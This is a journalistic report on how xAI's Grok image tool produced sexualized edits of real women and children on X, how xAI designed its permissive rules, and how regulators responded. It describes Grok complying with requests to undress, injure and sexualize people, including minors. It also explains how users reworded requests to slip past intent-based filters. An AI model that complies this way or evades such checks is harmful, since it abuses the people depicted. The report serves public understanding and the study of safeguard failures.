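# Grok's Sexualized Images of Women and Children in 2026: How They Were Made, Counted and Investigated

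## Grok, X and xAI before the scandal

In late December 2025 the social network X added a button that let users alter any picture on the site with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Within days people were using Grok to produce thousands of sexualized pictures of real women and children, typically by asking it to replace the person's clothes with a bikini or transparent clothing. Authorities in Europe, Asia and the Americas responded with investigations, lawsuits and, in a few countries, temporary blocks. New lawsuits were still being filed in November 2026.

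### What Grok is and how people reach it

Grok answers typed requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. xAI released Grok to paying subscribers of X in November 2023 and opened it to free users in December 2024. X describes Grok on its help pages as an assistant for answering questions, solving problems and brainstorming. Grok began generating images from written descriptions in August 2024. In March 2025 xAI added editing, which lets a user upload a photo, describe a change and get a new version back. The part of Grok that makes and edits images and short videos is called Grok Imagine, and xAI gave it a "spicy" setting for sexually suggestive material.

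People can use Grok on X, on grok.com, or through a phone app. In its App Store listing, xAI advertises creating pictures from text, turning photos into video, and making edits such as removing an object or changing a background. On X, users can chat with Grok privately or tag its account under a post. Tagging dates from March 2025, when heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* described people publicly asking the chatbot questions, with few restrictions.

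When someone tags @Grok on X, Grok's account replies with a public post in the thread under the original post. The woman in the photo, her followers and strangers can all see the picture and the request that produced it. A picture made in the app appears only on the user's screen unless they save or share it. This difference affects what a victim can do. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, directs people to X's reporting tools for Grok content on X, and to a flag icon for content in the app or on the website. The person depicted usually can't see a picture made in the app, so they can't use the icon to flag it.

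X and Grok together had about 520 million monthly users at the end of December 2025, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that the rocket company filed before selling shares to the public. About 89 million of them used Grok's AI features. Three months later, with the scandal well under way, about 117 million did. These are company estimates and they cover every use of Grok, most of which had nothing to do with editing photos.

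### The companies and their names

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, renamed it X, and founded xAI in March 2023. The two were separate companies until March 28, 2025, when xAI bought X. So by the time of the scandal, one parent company owned both the model that made the pictures and the site that displayed them. In its prospectus, SpaceX promotes X to investors as "a foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI business. This distribution also meant that an edited photo could reach an audience without leaving the company's products.

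SpaceX, which Musk also runs, bought xAI on February 2, 2026, about a month after the pictures became international news. The combined company was reportedly worth $1.25 trillion, according to Scientific American. Two days after the sale, Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI as deep in debt and under growing regulatory scrutiny because its chatbot had spread sexualized images. SpaceX accounts for both purchases as deals between companies under common control, because Musk controlled the companies on each side.

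The AI company's name then changed twice. In May 2026 Musk announced that xAI would stop existing as a separate company and that its products would carry the brand SpaceXAI, according to Tesla North's *Elon Musk Merges xAI Into SpaceX to Create New ‘SpaceXAI’ Brand* (2026). The rebranding followed in July. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) reports that on October 4 Musk said the unit would become SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence, after President Trump urged people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Lawsuits filed in January and November can therefore use different names for the same business. Oregon's complaint of November 2026 names four defendants, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (2026): SpaceX, X Corp., and two businesses named SpaceX Super Intelligence,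 one a corporation and the other a limited liability company. The simplest name for the AI company is still xAI, which is what it was called when most of the disputed pictures appeared.

### Nudification before Grok

Nudification means using AI to alter a photo so that a real person appears undressed or nearly so. Nonconsensual intimate imagery is a wider category that covers any sexual or nude picture of a real person, authentic or generated, made or shared without that person's consent. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) also includes threats to make or share such a picture, because people use these threats to extort money. Child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, is sexual imagery of minors, and in many countries the term includes generated images. Campaigners avoid the older phrases "deepfake pornography" and "child pornography" because, they argue,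 "pornography" implies consent, which the adults never gave and children cannot give.

The boundaries of these categories matter in the rest of this report. An adult whose photo is edited to show them in a bikini is a victim of nudification, but the image shows no more skin than a beach photo, and statutes differ on whether it counts as "intimate".

In December 2017, Reddit users were putting the faces of famous women onto nude bodies with software that required technical knowledge and gave uneven results. Two months later, Reddit banned the main group, which had more than 90,000 subscribers. Apps that anyone could use followed, including DeepNude, which had over 95,000 active users in 2019. With its successors, a customer uploads a photo, even a school yearbook portrait, and receives an undressed version within minutes, often for a fee.

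Ding and colleagues collect several estimates of the size of this trade. Graphika, a firm that maps online networks, followed 34 nudify services and found that they drew more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023 alone. The publication Indicator audited 85 nudify websites and found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, while Google's sign-in worked on 53. It estimated that the whole business was worth over $36 million. In 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photos, with 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. The two dollar figures measure different things. Some of the store apps presumably also edit photos in other ways, so the download count is better evidence of how easy the capability was to find than of how many people used it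 on someone they knew.

Anyone who wanted such a picture could therefore get one before Grok. People also used other general chatbots this way. Ding and colleagues note that Wired found users getting ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to strip women in photos down to bikinis. Grok made the process easier. The user of a nudify app has to find the service, often pay for it, upload a photo and then post the result on another site where people will see it. On X, a user only had to tag Grok in a reply to a woman's own post, and the picture appeared there, where she and others could see it.

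xAI also relied on fewer outside companies that could stop Grok by withdrawing a service. Mr.DeepFakes, a site for sexual deepfakes with more than 650,000 users, shut down in May 2025 after a supplier it relied on permanently withdrew its service. xAI ran the model, the chatbot and the social network itself, so the main businesses that could withhold a service from it were the app stores and the payment companies.

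### How a model edits a photograph

A computer stores a photo as a grid of color values. An image-editing model first condenses that grid into a smaller set of numbers that records what the photo shows and where, such as a face turned to the left, a blue shirt or a kitchen in the background. It also converts the user's instruction into numbers. The model can relate the two because its developer trained it on a very large number of captioned pictures, and often on before-and-after pairs with the instruction that links them, until it learned which words go with which shapes, textures and colors.

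Then it makes a new picture. Many models start with random visual noise and clean it up in steps, guided at each step by the original photo and the instruction. Others build the image piece by piece, predicting each piece from those already in place, much as a language model predicts the next word. Both methods are meant to replace what the instruction named and keep everything else, such as the face, the pose and the kitchen.

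The model has no information about the body under the clothes, so it invents a plausible one based on its training pictures. DeepNude, for example, could not produce images of men because its makers had trained it only on images of women. That the body is invented is little comfort to the person in the picture, whose face is real and whose acquaintances may have no way to tell that the image is fake. Ding and colleagues point out that even the cruder fakes of the 2010s did their victims extreme harm.

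The model changes a shirt into a bikini the same way it changes a shirt into a coat. A general editing tool has no separate undressing function that a company could leave out, so the company has to decide which edits to prevent, and where.

### Where a safeguard can sit

A company can first block an image at the request stage, before the model generates anything. A filter can reject listed words, and a second model can check the whole instruction and the accompanying photo to assess whether it shows a real person or a child. The company can also put rules in the system prompt, the instructions the chatbot receives before every user's message. These checks take little computation, but people get around them by rewording their requests. A more basic problem is that a filter can't determine consent from the text or the photo. "Put her in a bikini" contains no obscene word and may be a harmless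 request from someone editing her own holiday photo. A cautious company can refuse all such edits of real people, but this also blocks some legitimate requests.

A developer can also change the model itself by removing sexual pictures from the training data or training the model to decline requests. Removal matters because researchers have found known CSAM in LAION-5B, a huge public collection of images that developers used for training. But Ding and colleagues cite work showing that models can still generate CSAM after developers have filtered their data. A model can combine things it learned separately to produce an image unlike any it was trained on.

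A check on the output examines the finished picture before anyone receives it. If the picture shows a child in a sexual pose, the system can discard it no matter how the request was worded. But the checking software has to estimate age and degree of undress from an image, and it will make mistakes, blocking swimwear catalogs when set strictly and letting some abuse through when set loosely.

The last stage is distribution, where a company can keep generated pictures out of public threads, remove them on request, suspend accounts, or compare new uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. These measures act on pictures that already exist, so if a woman's photo has been circulating for a day, removing it limits the damage but doesn't undo it.

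These checks protect only the products in which a company installs them. One model can serve several products, as Ding and colleagues stress in their analysis of Grok, and a limit on one leaves the others open. A filter on @Grok replies does not cover the website unless xAI adds it there too. But xAI could control every one of these points. Ding and colleagues class its image model, Aurora, as closed, meaning that people use it through a chatbot or a paid connection and cannot download and alter it, so every request and every image passed through the company's systems.

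### Main events, May 2025 to November 2026

- **May 2025:** The first reports appear of users getting Grok to undress women in public replies on X.
- **Late December 2025:** X adds the edit image button, and requests for sexualized edits spread across the site.
- **January 9, 2026:** X limits images in @Grok replies to paying subscribers.
- **January 10, 2026:** Indonesia becomes the first country to block Grok.
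- **January 12, 2026:** Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, opens an investigation.
- **January 14, 2026:** xAI announces that X users can no longer use Grok to put real people in revealing clothing.
- **January 26, 2026:** The European Union announces its own investigation.
- **February 3, 2026:** French investigators search X's offices in Paris.
- **March 16, 2026:** Three teenagers from Tennessee sue xAI over sexual images that they allege a user made from their photos with Grok.
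- **June 11, 2026:** Canada's privacy commissioner finds that Grok's image generation broke Canadian privacy law.
- **November 23, 2026:** Oregon and Virginia announce lawsuits accusing the companies behind Grok and X of misleading consumers about safeguards.

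## How Grok's image tool was designed to allow sexual content

xAI sold Grok from the start as a chatbot that would answer what its competitors refused. In April 2023, as the law firm Lieff Cabraser recounts in its *Class Action Complaint* (2026) for the three Tennessee teenagers, Musk said he was planning an alternative to ChatGPT because he feared that OpenAI was making its chatbot "politically correct". The launch post that November, xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), advertised "a rebellious streak" and promised answers to "spicy questions" that most other AI systems rejected. The word applied only to text, because the first Grok could not make pictures. In the same post xAI wrote that it wanted to empower users with its tools, "subject to the law". On that view, a chatbot should refuse what is illegal and very little else. In 2025 xAI applied much the same approach to images.

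### Spicy mode

xAI released Grok Imagine on August 4, 2025. A user typed a description, picked one of the resulting images and turned it into a short video with one of four presets: Custom, Normal, Fun or Spicy. Musk said the tool was "optimized for maximum fun", according to Ticong (2025), in *From Taylor to Scarlett*. An xAI employee was more direct a few days before the launch, writing on X that the spicy mode "can do nudity". The employee's post has since disappeared, but the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's “Grok Imagine”* (2025) preserves the wording. At first only some paying subscribers could use the tool. On August 7 xAI made it free for everyone.

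The Verge's *Grok's ‘spicy’ video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025) describes a reporter's test of the mode the day after the launch. The reporter asked for pictures of Swift at a music festival, chose one in which she was fully dressed, and selected Spicy. Grok Imagine returned a video in which she took off most of her clothes. When the reporter typed a request for nude pictures, of Swift or of anyone else, the tool returned blank squares. So xAI had blocked typed requests for nudity but offered it through a preset. The preset did not always undress people, and some clips were only suggestive.

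xAI's own acceptable use policy prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", which is a fair description of that video. The age check was weak too. The Verge's reporter had to enter a birth year once, with no proof. The Consumer Federation found that the mobile app filled in the year 2000 by default, and that the website highlighted the button for people over 18. Apple's store rated the app for ages 13 and up, as Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) notes.

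xAI did hold one thing back. When the Consumer Federation tested the tool on August 11, it did not offer the spicy option for real photos that users uploaded. This limit may have been only days old, or xAI may have applied it unevenly, because The Verge's launch report, *xAI's new Grok image and video generator has a ‘spicy’ mode*, includes one user's account of the mode undressing a woman in an uploaded picture. It also left a gap for anyone famous enough for the model to draw from a name. But it gave some protection to people who weren't famous, whose likeness the model could usually get only from a photo.

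The company kept promoting the mode, advertising a version in October 2025 for "edgier, more visually daring narratives", according to Yona in *Tennessee Teens Bring Class-Action Suit Against Elon Musk and xAI*.

### The written rules

xAI publishes some of Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. xAI describes the collection as prompts for its chat assistant and for the @grok bot on X. A GitHub user, pre63 (2025), in *Safety Instructions*, kept a copy of the prompt for Grok 4, last edited on December 9, 2025, a few weeks before the edit image button appeared. Its key lines match those that Ars Technica's Belanger, in *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”*, quoted from xAI's own page in January 2026. She found that xAI had not changed the page for two months.

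The safety instructions came first in the prompt and overrode everything after them. xAI told Grok to refuse any request that showed "clear intent" to carry out a forbidden activity, and to answer requests that did not. The list of forbidden activities began with child sexual abuse material, including fictional depictions, and also covered hacking, drugs, weapons and attacks on infrastructure.

In doubtful cases, xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and avoid worst-case assumptions without evidence. As examples, it said that the words "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage, and that an AI-generated invoice was not necessarily fraudulent. It also told Grok to treat users as adults, not lecture them, and place no restrictions on fictional adult sexual content, even with dark or violent themes.

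Allowing some requests that contain "teenager" or "girl" is easy to defend. A nineteen-year-old is a teenager, many people call grown women girls, and a chatbot that refused every request containing either word would be useless for a lot of ordinary writing. But xAI applied the same presumption of innocence to requests about children as to requests about invoices. Wrongly trusting a user about an invoice may lose a business money that it can perhaps recover, whereas wrongly trusting a user about a girl's age may produce child abuse material. A cautious designer would demand more evidence of innocence when a request may involve a child, particularly if it is sexual.

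The list of forbidden activities also omitted nonconsensual sexual images of adults. xAI told Grok not to enforce "additional content policies", so Grok had little basis for applying the acceptable use policy's ban on pornographic likenesses. xAI permitted fictional sexual material but gave Grok no rule for distinguishing it from altered photos of real women.

xAI may also have run filters that it never published. Its description of the GitHub collection does not mention Grok Imagine either. The text is therefore good evidence of what xAI told the chatbot to do, and weaker evidence of why any particular picture got through. Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, suggests that the line about "teenage" and "girl" may even have backfired, since naming a word in a prompt can draw a model's attention to it. That is plausible, but he reports no test of it.

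### Why a filter for intent misses so much

A rule that blocks only requests with clear harmful intent is especially easy to get around, because a request reworded in harmless terms passes by default. Alex Georges, whose company AetherLab sells safeguards to AI developers, told Belanger that he could easily get harmful results by hiding his intent.

Innocent requests can also produce harmful pictures. A short request leaves most of the picture unspecified, and the model fills in the rest from patterns in its training images. If those images associate an everyday activity with very young people or with little clothing, Georges explained, a request for a picture of that activity can produce a sexualized picture of a child. Analyzing the user's wording would not prevent this, because the request itself is harmless.

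xAI knew that intent was hard to judge. In an August 2025 account of its safeguards, which Belanger cites, the company acknowledged the difficulty of telling "malignant intent" from "mere curiosity", but still expected Grok to decline requests that clearly sought to exploit children. The approach suits text better than pictures. When someone asks a general question about hacking, Grok can follow its instructions and give a broad answer that leaves out the usable details. It has no equivalent for a sexualized photo of a real person, since even a mild version may humiliate her.

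Georges recommends checking the finished image as well as the request, using separate models, because the biases that cause a generator to make a bad picture also make it unreliable at checking it. He has a commercial interest in this advice, and he acknowledged that he was making assumptions about xAI's internal checks. But Lieff Cabraser also lists output filters among the industry's standard measures. Salvaggio points out that X was already labeling some of Grok's images as unsafe for work and hiding them until a user clicked. The software that triggered the label could have blocked the image instead. He concedes that such software often makes mistakes, but X chose to publish the images it did catch behind a warning.

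### Staffing and training inside xAI

On February 2, 2026, the Washington Post published *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, an investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin that drew on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. It describes a company under pressure to make Grok popular. After Musk left his government role in May 2025, he was constantly at xAI's offices, promoting "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent talking to the chatbot. Within weeks xAI released Ani, an animated companion instructed to be jealous and possessive and to talk sexually.

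xAI also changed how it trained Grok. The company employs hundreds of people to label the chatbot's outputs so that engineers can improve them. It originally told staff on several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to make it. Two people said that rule had changed by the summer of 2025, and a worker on the image generator heard that labeling AI-made nudes was fine. Even before then, xAI had asked the labelers to sign a form acknowledging that they would see sexual and violent content.

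Starting in the spring of 2025, the image worker often saw requests to undress someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time. This is one person's impression of the requests they saw, so it can't be generalized to all users. But the worker's account suggests that people inside xAI could see the problem more than six months before the edit image button existed.

For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team consisted of two or three people, two of the Post's sources said, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens in similar roles. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. X had separate safety staff for the social network, but they had trouble working out which xAI team to contact. They usually looked for child abuse material by comparing uploads with a database of known illegal images, which would not include a newly generated picture.

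Those staff repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Management went ahead despite the warnings, so it is hard to know whether a bigger safety team would have made much difference. In early December, three of the senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and the model's behavior announced they were leaving. Musk, xAI and X did not respond to the Post's detailed questions.

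### The public warnings of 2025

On May 6, 2025, *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X* (Maiberg, 2025) reported on the technology site 404 Media that people were using Grok to undress women in photos the women had posted on X. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, had spotted the practice. According to Newcombe's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*, Grok refused to make anyone fully nude, but it replied in the same thread with a picture of the woman in lingerie or a bikini. The requests seemed to come from dozens of users at that point.

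Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes* reported that Grok began refusing such requests after the story appeared. So refusals were technically possible, but they did not last. In June, a post on X about Grok altering photos of women drew more than 27 million views, according to the Post.

Spicy mode brought a second round of warnings. RAINN, the largest US organization against sexual violence, published *Grok's 'Spicy' AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*. On August 14 the Consumer Federation and fourteen other groups asked state attorneys general, federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. They argued that xAI was knowingly helping people make images that 38 states had outlawed, and that its age check relied on manipulative design. They also warned that xAI could remove its limit on uploaded photos at any moment, "a small moderation choice" that would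 "unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

Futurism's *Grok's Populi* reports that in September, twelve current and former workers told Business Insider they regularly encountered sexually explicit material, including AI-generated child abuse material, in their work for xAI.

The flood of images the coalition had warned about came in late December, mainly from Grok's public account on X rather than the app the groups had tested. Winters (2026) made this point for the Consumer Federation on January 5 in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, writing that the earlier app had made it somewhat harder to use real photos, while the bot on X now undressed people on command. He attributed the result to "foreseeable and purposeful choices" by people at the company. Oregon and Virginia make a similar allegation in the suits they filed in November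 2026, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026).

### Can a company allow adult content and still block child abuse material?

Lieff Cabraser, the firm representing the teenagers, goes further, claiming that a model that can create sexualized images of adults "cannot be prevented from creating ...". If this is true, xAI accepted the production of child sexual abuse material when it chose to allow adult content.

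The claim is close to right about the model alone, since a model that can draw children and can draw sexual scenes can combine the two. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* describes another complaint, which alleges that xAI never filtered sexual material out of its training data and that Grok could not have made the deepfakes if xAI had done so. The second allegation goes too far, given the evidence on filtered models that Ding and colleagues cite, but filtering would probably have helped.

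People use the model through a product, though, and the product has its own checks. The Verge's reporter also tried spicy mode on realistic pictures of children. The option was still on the menu, but in every test Grok Imagine added only ordinary movement. xAI therefore allowed sexualized videos of an adult and blocked them for children on the same tool in the same week, which shows that "cannot be prevented" is too absolute. But a few direct attempts by one reporter are a much easier test than thousands of people looking for a way around the block, so the safeguard may still have been weak.

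How often a safeguard fails matters more than whether it can ever fail. Musk said that people had made more than 34 million images within days of the launch. If one request in 10,000 had sought a sexualized picture of a child, there would have been 3,400 attempts. A system that failed 1 percent of the time would have produced 34 such pictures, and one that failed 30 percent of the time would have produced 1,020. Georges used these two failure rates in a hypothetical comparison between companies, and nobody has measured the real ones. A company with this many users has to expect some failures, but it can greatly reduce their number.

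Allowing adult content makes it harder to reduce sexualized images of children. A company that bans all sexualized images can block a picture without deciding how old the person looks. If it permits them for adults, its software has to estimate age every time, and the errors will cluster around people in their late teens. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, made the general point in Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* (2025) that without a hard line, a company gets a more complex problem "with more gray areas". I think this is the defensible version of the plaintiffs' claim.

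xAI's case for permissiveness starts from the adults who want such material. Erotic fiction and drawings of imaginary adults are lawful in many countries, they need not involve any real person, and a user may reasonably object when a chatbot refuses to help with them. Musk has set the US standard at what an R-rated film could show of "imaginary adult humans", and he has gone to court on free-speech grounds against Minnesota's ban on nudification technology, as CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images* reports.

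This argument is reasonable for imaginary people, but it offers little support for editing photos of real ones. A company can allow the first and refuse the second, and the two are often easier to tell apart than a 17-year-old girl and a 19-year-old woman, because the system can detect when a user has supplied a photo. xAI already made this distinction in August 2025, when it withheld the "spicy" option from uploaded pictures.

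## How the edit button turned ordinary photos into public sexual images

Just before midnight on New Year's Eve, Julie Yukari, a 31-year-old musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo on X that her fiancé had taken of her in bed, in a red dress, with her black cat. The next day she saw notifications that users were asking Grok to strip her down to a bikini. She didn't think much of it because she assumed the chatbot would refuse. "I was naive," she said in Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026). Nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating on X.

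Grok posted the altered pictures in the replies under Yukari's photo, so anyone who opened the post could see that Grok would comply and what to type. When she protested on X, many copycats asked Grok for even more explicit pictures of her.

### Two ways to edit a stranger's photo

The people who targeted Yukari publicly tagged Grok to make their requests, which was possible before the edit image button existed. xAI let the @Grok account generate images in March 2025 and edit them about a month later, according to *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's report on an investigation under the country's privacy law for businesses. By May, people were tagging Grok in replies to undress women in photos, a practice that seems to have caught on first in Kenya, as Newcombe noted.

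The Commissioner dates the edit image button to December 23–24, 2025. Creative Bloq collected posts from December 24 warning people to stop sharing real-life photos on X. Musk promoted the feature at about the same time, with a demonstration video in which a user added two children to a photo of a couple, according to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025). According to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025), users of X's mobile app could already press and hold a picture to edit it with Grok by April 2025, but few people would have found that menu by accident. On the website, the new button appeared whenever the mouse passed over an image.

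Clicking the button takes the user to grok.com, and X does not notify the person who posted the original picture. The edited picture stays on grok.com, out of public view, until the user downloads it, posts it or shares a link to it, whereas an edit requested by tagging Grok in a reply is public from the start.

The Commissioner found that the trouble arose mainly through @Grok, which had been able to edit photos for eight months, although news reports often blamed the edit button. For example, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) connected the flood of complaints to the button's launch. The button probably contributed by showing everyone on X that Grok could alter any picture they saw. It may also have produced many abusive images that only their makers have seen. Researchers can collect what @Grok posts in public but not what people make privately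 on grok.com, and xAI told the Commissioner that it had no reliable way to break down the harmful images made there.

Grok had also become better at editing photos of people. In the summer of 2025, xAI replaced its Aurora model with Grok Imagine, which kept faces closer to the original photo. Women targeted in December were therefore likely to be more recognizable in the edited images than those targeted in May.

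### What was new compared with nudify apps

Unlike many nudify services, X offered Grok's image features for free, with daily limits, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Most people who used the features apparently paid nothing. *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026), by AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates online platforms, found that verified users accounted for only 22 percent of @Grok's images in its sample before X restricted the feature on January 9. Verified users include X's paying subscribers.

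Users also had a ready supply of photos in other people's posts. For the AI Forensics report *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between December 25 and January 1. Nearly all were replies, and in 97.5 percent of those, the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. This figure covers every use of Grok, including innocent questions, and only about a quarter of the posts asked for an image. But it shows that tagging Grok under other people's posts was already normal on X, and people asking for bikini pictures used the feature in the same way.

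The biggest difference from nudify apps was that the images were public. A nudify app's victim may never learn that the picture exists, but women on X found the pictures while scrolling through their mentions, as The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* describes. Daisy Dixon, a philosophy lecturer at Cardiff University whom users targeted repeatedly, called posting the images back to the victim a "power move" in The Independent's *I feel violated and dehumanised after X's Grok AI stripped me naked*. Someone who only wanted a sexual picture could have made it privately, so many of the people tagging Grok seem to have wanted the woman to see it, or other users to see them doing it.

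### How the trend spread

The Quint, an Indian news site, searched X for the start of this wave and found a successful request from December 17, a week before the edit button appeared. *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) cites an analysis by the newsletter Garbage Day, which found that a growing number of users were getting Grok to show people in scanty and then transparent clothing on December 20–22. The Quint found that requests increased on December 27 and reached the hundreds by December 30. The targets included ordinary people, models, celebrities and politicians. X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that they became aware of the problem on December 28.

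On December 31 Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women's Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026) credits him with starting the trend, but users were already requesting such images before his post, though he did give the trend an enormous audience. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok posted about fourteen times as many images in the nine days from December 31 as in the nine days before. Some of that increase would probably have happened without him, since the requests were already multiplying.

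Some of the attention came from women who chose to take part. Sophie Rain, a creator on the subscription site OnlyFans, joined in to attract viewers, and her posts drew 30 million impressions on January 2 alone, according to esports.gg's *How “Hey Grok” turned X’s AI into a sexualized free-for-all*. Such posts may have made the requests look to other users like a game that everyone had agreed to play.

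The Quint suggests that money was another motive, because X rewards paying subscribers whose posts attract attention. This may explain some of the most visible accounts, but it can't explain most of the images if verified users made only 22 percent of them. Imitation is a better explanation for the rest, because other users could see every successful request and copy it.

Many requests were undisguised. Bouchaud found that "her", "put", "remove", "bikini" and "clothing" were among the most common words people used to request images. X and xAI, however, told the Canadian commissioner that "adversarial users" had deliberately got around the safeguards by using harmless-sounding words. Some users did, and people on Reddit and Discord traded wording that worked. Nana Nwachukwu, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin who studied the trend as it happened, told The Quint that a model might wrongly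 treat a request for a bikini as a routine change of clothes. She found it much harder to excuse Grok's compliance with openly sexual requests to enlarge a woman's breasts or turn her around.

### Violence and extremist symbols

Within days, people were asking Grok to add injuries as well as bikinis. Hunter's *X users tell Grok to undress women and girls in photos* describes pictures of women with black eyes and fearful expressions. Woman & Home's *Are you at risk of being 'digitally stripped'?* reports that others asked for bruises or blood, and a University of Oxford commentary mentions women tied up or gagged. Several of these pictures depict what would be serious crimes against a real, identifiable woman.

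Users also asked for political symbols, such as a Confederate flag bikini on a photo of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister. By January 7 some were putting women in swastika bikinis, including a Jewish survivor of the Holocaust, according to a Decoherence Media report that Harrison Dupré cites. Bouchaud also found Nazi and Islamic State propaganda among @Grok's images. Some of the requests for it named the symbols, so xAI's filters were missing extremist material as well as sexual material.

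The newsletter Deepfake Watch relays a report by Eliot Higgins, the founder of Bellingcat, that users had also used Grok to undress the body of a dead woman in a photo. She had been shot dead by US immigration officers in Minneapolis.

Bouchaud describes teenage victims, mostly girls, who had posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for something innocent, such as a portrait as a ballerina. Other users, mostly male, then replied with their own requests. Under one post, users asked Grok to mock the girl's body, dress her in a Nazi uniform and depict explicit sexual abuse, and Grok complied with every request. xAI had nothing in place to stop strangers from using a teenager's post this way.

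### What the victims described

Yukari told Reuters that she began the year wanting to hide from everyone and "feeling shame for a body that is not even mine". Samantha Smith, whose photo users also altered, told the BBC that she knew the body wasn't hers, but the picture looked and felt like her, and it was as violating as if someone had posted a real nude (Cress, *Woman felt 'dehumanised' after Musk's Grok AI used to digitally remove her*). Both women's protests prompted people to ask Grok for more such images.

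People first used Grok to give Dixon clown makeup or different clothes, which she took as an attempt to mock her and diminish her authority. After she posted a gym photo in January, they moved on to putting her in bikinis, exaggerating her body parts and making videos of her. Grok also fulfilled a request to show her heavily pregnant and wearing a wedding ring. She told Columbia Gorge News that she felt frightened and physically unsafe. "Someone has hijacked your digital body," she said in AFP's *UK woman felt 'violated, assaulted' by deepfake Grok images* (2026), adding that rage had since largely replaced her fear.

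Evie, a 22-year-old photographer, told The Independent that she had received more than 100 sexualized images of herself in less than a week. Jessaline Caine, a survivor of child sexual abuse, said that on January 6 Grok would still sexualize a photo of her as a fully clothed three-year-old. She thought of children now going through what she went through, with "a new layer of evil" added.

These accounts come from women who were willing to talk to reporters, so they can't establish how common each kind of harm was. Women who deleted their photos and left X are less likely to be included. Still, women in different countries independently described the same feelings of exposure and shame, and several faced further abuse for objecting. Victims who expect such abuse have good reason to stay silent, so the number of public complaints is a poor guide to the number of victims.

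### What happened when they complained

Ashley St. Clair is a conservative commentator who has a young son with Musk and was in a custody dispute with him. According to Hunter, a friend texted her on the evening of January 4 that people were using Grok to make sexual images of her. One was made from a photo of St. Clair at 14. Another showed her bent over and barely clothed, with her toddler's backpack behind her.

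She reported the posts to X, which deleted some and told her that others broke no rules. She said she had used the same channels as everyone else and received no special treatment. Dawn's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot is facing widespread backlash on X* (2026) reproduces a post in which she asked anyone else whom Grok had undressed in childhood photos to contact her. She told Fortune (2026) that many of the accounts targeting her belonged to verified users. If so, X presumably had payment details for at least some of them. She later sued xAI.

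The Independent saw replies in which X told other women that it had found "no violations" in degrading pictures they had reported, although some of those pictures later disappeared without explanation. The women's main complaint was that they had never posed for the pictures or agreed to them. X's reviewers may have ignored this and reasoned only that a bikini isn't nudity.

X told the Canadian commissioner that by March 6, 2026, it had removed 126 posts as child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate imagery after reports from users in Canada, where it had about 8.8 million daily users. The figure includes only posts that someone reported and X agreed were violations, so it is better evidence of how X handled complaints than of how many Canadians suffered this abuse.

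Dawn found that some users tried to protect themselves by publicly telling Grok not to alter their photos, and Grok replied that it would respect their wishes. The reply was only generated text, and xAI would have had to build a system to apply it to other users' requests. X offered no setting to block edits when it launched the button. Some users suggested uploading pictures as GIFs, a format on which the button did not appear, but this reduced image quality. Tools that artists use to disrupt AI training did not prevent editing.

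The surest protection was to stop posting photos. When St. Clair spoke out, people she called "Elon acolytes" told her to log off if she didn't like what Grok was doing to her. She replied that X could not be the public square its supporters claim it is if women had to leave it to avoid sexual abuse by its chatbot.

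## How many images were made, and how researchers counted them

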